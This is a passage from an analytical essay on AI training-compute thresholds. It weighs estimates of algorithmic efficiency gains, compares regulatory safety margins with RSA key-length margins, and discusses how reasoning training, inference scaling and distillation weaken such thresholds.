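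The estimated rate of progress also depends on the test score used for comparison. Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied a hundred models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. They also showed that comparing models at a single chosen accuracy can change the estimate about tenfold. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new method seems to save little, but the old method might need vastly more compute to reach a hard target, which makes the savings look very large.

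Regulators care about the hard targets because a compute threshold is meant to mark capabilities near the limit of what is possible when the threshold is set.

### Catching up with an older capability

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for something a model can already do, from frontier progress, which is the contribution of better algorithms to improving the best models.

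A fixed threshold erodes mainly through catch-up progress, in which developers reproduce an older capability with less compute. If that compute falls below the threshold, the regulator misses the model whether its developer invented a new method or copied someone else's. Copying is often easier because, once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output (distillation). They also know that the capability is achievable and may know roughly how the first developer achieved it.

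Scher plotted trend lines for the smallest amount of training compute that had so far reached each of twelve capability levels, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The levels were scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and the compute estimates came from Epoch AI. Across the levels, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year. The weighted average was 57, which the paper's title rounds to 60.

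The weighted average depends heavily on one level, 45 points on the index, where the compute requirement fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on about seven months of releases. Without that level, the average drops from 57 to about 25. The trend line for that level starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

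A critic on LessWrong suspected that Grok 3 and one other wasteful model accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44 and a median of 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. Scher's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

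Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen make a high estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. It also cost more to run, because it generates a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Part of the compute saved in training was therefore used at inference instead, which a training threshold does not count. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, since running a model for a single harmful task is usually cheap.

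Ho reviewed these and other estimates and settled on a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. He does not claim much precision for it and says it might vary from day to day.

### Estimates from 2026

Estimates of algorithmic progress from a single dataset can span almost the whole published range. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. They also looked for the smallest training run that reached a fairly low score,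 which a model had first passed in January 2023. Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

The figure of 3.5 describes typical models, while the other two describe the most efficient ones. Regulators have to worry about the most efficient models, because a single developer can bring a capability below the threshold. But the 8,000-fold fall is for an easy target, and may depend on a few models that small developers specialised or distilled from larger ones. The 50-fold fall is probably a better guide to erosion, though it is also for a low score.

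Mertens and colleagues also found that compute efficiency differs widely between models of the same age. Even among models from a single company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The compute that a capability needs is therefore a wide range in practice, not the single number C that the simple model assumes, and at any moment a threshold will catch some models and miss others that are just as capable.

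At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance, and the best models in the dataset used nearly 5,000 times more of it at the end of the period than at the start. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz explain that frontier developers can stay ahead even as old capabilities get cheaper, because the methods that let a small company match last year's leader also let the leader do more with its larger budget. New dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first in very large training runs, above the threshold, and to spread below it later.

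According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. The report estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

How fast a threshold erodes also depends on the capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of compute in the main training run. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A threshold chosen for mathematical reasoning would therefore have eroded faster than one chosen for the more stable skills.

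The lowest of the new estimates comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe, and the 2025 text was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 text. Using both, the gain was 1.57 a year. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better training text, and Epoch AI's Ho suspects the same is true of larger models.

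| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Scher | lines on a graph, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57; overall view 20 (2 to 200) |
| Ho | review of published estimates | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 for typical models; 6 or more for the most efficient from major developers |
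| Patel and Han | experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The narrow interval in the last row is a little misleading because it covers only random variation in one experiment, which used small models, easy multiple-choice tests and a single recipe for each year. Patel and Han expect that many improvements help only larger models, which would explain why their figure is below 3.

### Gains that depend on scale

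The strongest evidence that size matters is an ablation experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with modern methods, then removed the improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements saved surprisingly little compute. Each saved less than a factor of four, and only a few, such as the Adam optimizer, reached about two. Today's language models use the transformer architecture, while most developers before 2017 used an older one called the LSTM. For the smallest models, even a transformer with all the modern improvements was only 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was still less than 100-fold, far short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate.

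Training larger models revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues, it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The other improvement that depended strongly on scale was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.23 per year. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed the remaining factor of 2.6.

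These totals are extrapolated far beyond the measurements. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, which is at least five orders of magnitude short of 10^23. The experiments also left out better training data and the later stages of training. The general finding seems sound to him, since researchers already had evidence that some architectures scale better than others, but he does not want to rely too heavily on one paper.

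The finding means that small developers miss out on much of the progress in algorithms. Over a decade, that progress made training perhaps a few dozen times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, but thousands of times more efficient for the largest developers. This is another reason to doubt that anyone will soon train a dangerous model at home. It is much less reassuring about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a company that trains with 10^23 FLOP is a hundred times below the threshold and still large enough to get most of the benefit of a transformer.

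Small developers can also get around the problem by distillation. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The larger model has to exist first, and the usual way of counting compute leaves out what was used to train it.

A deeper problem with the simple model is that g depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models of one modern transformer design without improving it. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but it doesn't improve when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size.

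When governments chose their thresholds in 2023, leading developers had already switched to transformers and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Those were one-time gains, so progress before 2023 may overstate how fast the thresholds have eroded since. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, probably add up to less than a tenfold gain. Yet the compute needed for a given benchmark score kept falling quickly between 2023 and 2025. Much of that fall probably came from better data, distillation and training in reasoning, which don't require a new architecture.

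A strict threshold might change the direction of research. So far, progress has favoured large training runs because the leading companies spend their money on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a greater worry if the threshold is used as a cap than if it is used as a filter.

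The rate g may also not stay constant. Progress on many older computing problems has slowed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that researchers improved 34% of the known families of algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Algorithmic progress in AI could instead speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli models this feedback loop in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and it becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the current rate of efficiency progress, for which his sources give estimates that differ by an order of magnitude.

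For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it still seems reasonable to plan over the next few years as if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. The lower end fits the statistical estimates for typical models, and the upper end allows for developers who are good at copying others. A regulator using this range would expect the compute needed to match a model at the threshold to fall tenfold in one to two years.

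### The price of an image classifier

The cost of training an image classifier has fallen much as the cost of factoring RSA-129 did. Heim and Pilz report that training a model to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is at least a 200-fold fall in four years.

These figures also allow a rough split of the fall in cost between cheaper computation and better algorithms. The computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over four years. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40, and only this factor erodes a compute threshold. Together the two factors give about 160, close to the observed fall.

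Similarly, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent $73 training a language model to match GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold fall over seven years might break down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from better engineering, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The last two together reduce the number of operations 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is an outsider's guess, but it shows how much further the price of training can fall than the number of operations.

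### Is AI progress faster than progress in factoring?

The results on factoring can be turned into yearly rates too.

| Task | Period | What fell | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | price | 3.8 |
| Matching GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | price | 2.5 |
| Factoring a 512-bit modulus | 1994–2015 | price | about 1.6 |
| ImageNet at 93% accuracy | 2012–2022 | operations | 2.5 |
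| Factoring, by Odlyzko's estimate | about 1974–1994 | computation | 1.8 |
| Factoring, from the 512-bit record to RSA-768 | 1999–2009 | processor time, adjusted for clock speed | 1.3 |

Progress has been faster in AI than in cryptanalysis, whether measured by price or by computation. The gap is wider than the table shows if one accepts the higher estimates for recent language models. But Patel and Han's estimate for small models, a factor of 1.57 a year, is almost exactly the rate that Lenstra and Verheul assumed for factoring.

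Rates of algorithmic progress in factoring and AI can be compared only roughly. Factoring a 512-bit modulus was the same problem in 1994 as in 2015, and anyone can check the answer by multiplication, whereas two language models with the same test score may differ greatly in what else they can do. Grace's factoring records combine gains from hardware and algorithms, and choosing a baseline is as much of a problem as it is in AI. Measured against the 1978 formula, better methods improved the factoring of RSA-129 by a factor of only 1.1 a year. In both fields the gains also grow with the size of the problem, as the number field sieve and the transformer show. The rates therefore support the claim that AI methods have recently improved faster than factoring methods ever did for long, but not a precise ratio between the two.

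By a rough comparison, a margin for algorithmic progress would run out much sooner in AI than in cryptography. Lenstra and Verheul's 16,384-fold allowance for better factoring algorithms was meant to last 21 years. If AI algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would use up the same allowance in just under nine years. At tenfold a year, it would last a little over four.

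## Does a safety margin cost a regulator what it costs a cryptographer?

A safety margin is a far greater burden for a regulator than for a cryptographer. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 bits to 2,048 makes signing at most eight times slower and the best known attack about four billion times harder. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 in mid-2025 would have covered roughly ten times as many models, and better algorithms would probably use up that hundredfold margin in two to four years. A regulator can reduce the burden by requiring little of each developer, but this does not work for every kind of rule.

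### What a longer key costs

A cryptographer who expects better attacks makes the key longer, but a regulator who expects better training methods has to lower the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold would no longer cover a dangerous model once developers can train one with less compute.

A longer key means a little more work for its user and vastly more for an attacker. When a regulator lowers a compute threshold, developers whose models used to be exempt have more work to do, but a dangerous model is no harder to train.

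The main drawback of a longer RSA key is slower computation. According to the publisher Feisty Duck, signing speed matters most in practice, because a server signs for many clients while each client deals with only a few servers. strongSwan's *Speed Comparison of Public Key Algorithms* (2009) reports that one core of a laptop processor, using the fastest of three software libraries, made 724 signatures a second with a 1,024-bit key and 242 with a 1,536-bit key. Lengthening the key by half made signing take about three times as long. The same table lists the strength of the two keys as 73 and 89 bits, so an attacker needs 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work to break the longer one.

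The designers' cube rule predicts a slowdown by a factor of 1.5^3, or about 3.4, close to the measured figure. The table below uses the rule to estimate signing times for longer keys on the same processor, and lists the security strength NIST assigns to each key length.

| Key length | Time per signature | NIST strength | Attacker's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 1.4 milliseconds (measured) | 80 bits | 1 |
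| 2,048 bits | up to 11 milliseconds | 112 bits | 4.3 billion |
| 3,072 bits | up to 37 milliseconds | about 128 bits | 280 trillion |

NIST rates the 1,024-bit key somewhat higher than strongSwan does, but a difference of seven bits hardly matters next to gains of this size.

Lengthening a key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits adds at most 26 milliseconds per signature on a processor from 2009 and makes the signature 128 bytes longer. It also multiplies the attacker's work by about 65,000. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that hardware and algorithms would each halve the cost of an attack every 18 months. At that rate the extra strength lasts about 12 years, and by then the user will have a faster processor too.

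### How many models a lower threshold adds

Heim and Koessler sorted possible thresholds by their distance from the most advanced models of 2024. A threshold of 10^26 operations or more would cover only models beyond the frontier, and one between 10^25 and 10^26 would cover models at the frontier. A lower threshold, between 10^24 and 10^25, would provide a "margin of safety". They considered this option very cautious and the most likely of the three to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

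*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which by the end of 2023 contained 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. A regulator who wanted a tenfold margin below 10^25 would have had to cover almost five times as many models, and a hundredfold margin would have meant more than 13 times as many.

These figures understate the burden of a safety margin, because smaller models often fail to meet the database's criteria for notability, such as wide use or a record test score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 counted as notable. At about the same time, Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP.

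The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows over time. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times and got these medians, with 90% intervals, for the number of models released by the end of each year.

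| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 models fits the forecast well, since the midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. But Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, because companies often keep their training compute secret. It estimated some figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list includes two models with estimates above 10^26, one of them speculative.

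Epoch AI also forecast how many models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It expected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies compete near the frontier, and 235 by the start of 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

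Neither forecast gives the number of models that a particular law will cover. For instance, the EU does not regulate models available only in China, but it may regulate companies that modify someone else's model, which Kumar and Manning did not count. The upward trend is more reliable than any single number. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds.

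Faster computers reduce the time it takes to use a long RSA key, but they also push more models above a fixed compute threshold, which gives the regulator more work.

### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress gives regulators reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. If a capability needs a third of the compute it used to, the threshold has to fall by the same factor to keep tracking that capability. But more efficient training also brings the capability within reach of startups and university groups. Regulating them all would burden them and be expensive for the government, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

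Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms can let more developers train with a given amount of compute. This is a little imprecise, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs the same whatever the algorithm. More developers can afford such a run when chips get cheaper or budgets grow. Better algorithms add to the number of regulated developers mainly when the regulator lowers the threshold to account for the improvement.

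In 2024, the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the price of computation halves every 2.1 years. By 2027, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run of that size would cost about $96,000. A threshold kept at 10^25 FLOP would apply to runs costing $2.6 million or more. To keep covering only developers who could spend $7 million, the regulator would have to raise the threshold to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. After three years, the thresholds under the two policies, one tracking capability and the other tracking spending, would differ by a factor of more than 70.

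The price drop in this example is not extreme. Scharre estimated in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. It may not need to fall that fast, or at all, because a given capability may become less dangerous over time, for example as society learns to defend against it. Regulators may also find that they were too cautious. GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both released in 2023, are on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and neither has caused a catastrophe, so it would make little sense to keep lowering the threshold to cover smaller training runs that reach the same capabilities. If a threshold is low mainly because nobody yet knows which models are dangerous, Heim and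 Koessler expect it to rise as regulators learn more.

A threshold that rose with the largest training run would at least keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 15 new models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model to date. But the gap between such a threshold and the compute needed for older capabilities would grow even faster than it does with a fixed threshold.

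### Leaders and followers

Separating two effects of cheaper training makes it easier to see what each policy would miss. Heim and Pilz describe both in a summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields better performance over time.

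If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's last model. The leader, on its existing budget, can then build a model that would previously have cost ten times as much.

A high threshold suits the performance effect, since new dangers should appear first in the leading developers' models. The access effect calls for a low threshold, because developers with much smaller budgets later build models with the same dangers. Cryptographers do not face this choice, because a key that withstands the best-equipped attacker also withstands all the others. A compute threshold that covers the leading developer, however, may miss everyone who follows.

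How much this matters depends on what happens during the time between the first dangerous model and its imitations, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period. They suggest that leading companies could use this time to warn governments and build defences. For example, a more advanced model might find security holes in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them. If that works, a regulator can let the older capability fall below the threshold without much harm.

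Heim and Pilz think biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model would do little to help defenders. A lower threshold would be most valuable in such fields, but it would have to keep falling as more developers caught up. The critical period may also be short. Scharre expected developers without access to the newest chips to be only two to three years behind the frontier if better algorithms remained widely available.

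The simple model behind the two effects assumes that every developer gets the same improvements and that budgets stay constant. But the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the critical period. A leader can also end that period immediately by publishing an AI model's parameters. Lowering the threshold would not help then, because anyone could download the model without training anything.

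### When a light filter is affordable

The burden of a margin also depends on what the law requires of each developer. If developers only have to send in a form, it may be reasonable to cover ten times as many models. An official who spent two days on each of Epoch AI's 324 models would need about three working years, which most governments could afford.

The EU already applies lighter duties to general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the first step is only a notification, and the provider can send arguments against the classification with it, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*.

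The American states also limit the burden by reserving their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A state could greatly lower its compute threshold without imposing those duties on startups. But the access effect often brings dangerous capabilities within reach of the same small developers that the revenue test exempts.

A light filter is also less useful than a longer key. The longer key stops the attacker by itself, while a notification only tells an official that a model exists. Someone still has to test whether the model is dangerous and act on the result to prevent harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a low threshold burdens regulators who want to check companies' reports. A small staff with several hundred reports could easily overlook one about a dangerous model.

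Duties can also become heavier after a government has chosen its threshold. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more complex than that title suggests. The Commission's powers also cover providers in the lower tier, so the EU's light duties now come with a risk of serious enforcement.

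Approval regulation would make a low threshold very expensive. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for AI modelled on US aircraft certification. A developer would need the regulator's permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. The regulator would monitor the training and agree on safety experiments with the developer, who could release the model only after it had passed them. Two of the difficulties the proposal lists are the cost of this process and the possibility that a compute threshold might subject too many safe models to it.

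The proposal also relies on the number of regulated models being small, because dangerous capabilities require large investments. Regulators could perhaps certify 15 models a year in this way. They would struggle with hundreds, most of them harmless, and examining the harmless models would delay them in examining the dangerous ones.

A margin is even harder to justify for a cap. Lowering a cap a hundredfold to allow for better algorithms would forbid harmless training runs along with dangerous ones, and reducing paperwork could not make up for that.

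## How does training compute differ from factoring work?

Factoring work is the computation needed for one exact task, splitting a modulus into its primes. Training compute only partly determines what an AI model can do, and nobody can measure a model's abilities exactly. Most of the differences between the two make RSA too optimistic a precedent for AI thresholds. The main exception is that a broken key exposes old secrets, whereas an outdated threshold mostly affects new models.

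### A fixed number and a moving target

A modulus never changes, and anyone can check its factors by multiplying them. AI researchers have no equivalent. They usually treat two models as equally capable if both get the same score on a test, but a test stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI follows the scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A regulator who had defined a capability as 90% on MMLU could not use the test to tell GPT-4.1 from a far stronger model.

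Epoch AI deals with this by merging many tests into one index and estimating how much less compute newer models need to reach the same value. An index stays useful longer than a single test, but it is an average, and the benefit of extra compute varies a great deal between tests. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher on every test. But when both models spent longer on their answers, the larger one improved about five times as fast as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and more slowly than the smaller one on tau2-bench, a test of customer service using software tools. The amount of compute needed for "the same capability" therefore depends on which test is chosen to measure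 it.

The RSA precedent makes it look too easy to tell when a compute threshold has eroded. A published factorization shows that a key length is within reach, but regulators could argue for years about whether a smaller model has the capability a threshold was meant to mark. Developers also tune their models to popular tests, so scores may exaggerate how far a threshold has eroded.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a regulator does not need an exact answer. Published estimates agree that algorithms are improving but disagree about how fast. That agreement is enough to show that a threshold needs review, but not how far to move it. The cryptographer's target is also a little less fixed than it seems, because factoring is only a stand-in for breaking RSA, as the forgery method of November 2026 showed.

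### Prediction error and danger

A formula relates the length of an RSA modulus to the work of factoring it. Anyone who factors the modulus can recover the private key, so there is no further step to estimate.

Scaling laws relate training compute only to loss, or prediction error. No formula predicts abilities from loss, or danger from abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the link between compute and loss as fairly smooth, but the link to real-world abilities as neither smooth nor predictable.

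OpenAI made this gap easier to see in November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pre-training is the main run, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki expressed the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

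Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Abilities, however, changed a great deal in those years. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

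Capability had earlier accelerated while loss barely changed, but this pattern then reversed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that measures of capability have not sped up to match.

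The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own private code, and according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Nobody seems to think that loss predicts particular abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls a little further, but admits "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

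Lenstra and Verheul could convert an allowance for better algorithms into a number of bits, and those bits into years of protection. A regulator who lowers a compute threshold tenfold cannot calculate how much danger this avoids. This is another way in which relying on the history of RSA keys leads to too much confidence in AI thresholds.

Heim and Koessler agree that risk estimates and capability tests would track danger more closely than compute does, but point out that these are much harder to measure. That is a reasonable defense of using compute as a filter, which works tolerably well as long as danger tends to rise with compute. A cap needs a more reliable link between the two, because the government has to justify forbidding every training run above it. The formula for factoring doesn't measure harm either, since harm depends on what the key protected. But the owner of a key usually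 knows how valuable the secret is and can choose the length accordingly.

### What happens after pre-training

Once someone has factored a modulus, more computation adds nothing, but a language model is far from finished when pre-training ends. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a grading system rewards the good ones. Users can later let the model work longer on each question or connect it to other software.

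These later stages mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of total training compute at the time. Models with similar pre-training can now have very different abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index of capability tests.

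| Models | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | about equal | 127 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital notes that the scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic ran the tests with different settings. Still, a 22-point gap between models with about the same loss is hard to dismiss. GPT-4.5 is perhaps more striking, since it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

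Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model with little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Epoch AI's best guesses are that OpenAI built o1 on top of GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute of the original pre-training. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

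The model DeepSeek R1-Zero is a clearer example. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. These tests all have definite answers, which makes success easy to reward, so the gains may be smaller in work where answers are harder to check.

The EU and the American states count reasoning training in their compute totals, but they give every operation equal weight. Epoch AI reported that compute spent on reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace has to end once reasoning training makes up most of the budget, because a company would then have to raise its total compute to do more of it. Total compute would become a more informative measure again, but it would still count operations equally even when they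 improve a model by very different amounts.

#### More computation per answer

Inference compute can partly replace training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* recounts that OpenAI's o1 announcement showed accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing compute threshold counts training compute, and none imposes a duty on inference.

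Ruiloba Portilla measured how much extra inference makes up for less training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed roughly 111,000 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4. The difference in inference compute may be smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and do less arithmetic per token.

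Cutting training compute tenfold therefore requires roughly ten times as much compute for every answer. That is a bad trade for a company with millions of users but a much better one for someone who wants a single answer, which is why Scher thought inference costs offered little protection against catastrophic misuse.

The trade between training compute and work per answer also has limits. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10^24 in one that does more work per answer. If Ruiloba Portilla's ratio of tokens held over that range, the second model would need about 200 times as many tokens. It might never reach the capability, because in every period he studied, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens. But that number has generally grown over time, so newer models can benefit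 from longer reasoning than older ones could.

Ord is also concerned that inference may matter more inside the laboratories than outside them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, he distinguishes inference for users from inference used as part of a larger training programme. A laboratory could give a model a lot of inference compute, collect its best work and train the next model on it. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether any company does this in a repeating loop, but found that the conditions for it are in place. Models are getting smaller for the amount of compute used on them, which makes them cheaper to run, and the cost of running one standard benchmark at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

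#### Models trained from other models

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from examples produced by a larger one, "decouples" what a model can do from the original training run, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Epoch AI reports that current policies typically leave the compute used to train the larger model and generate the examples out of the smaller model's total.

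The practice is common at leading companies because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models using a much larger one, Behemoth.

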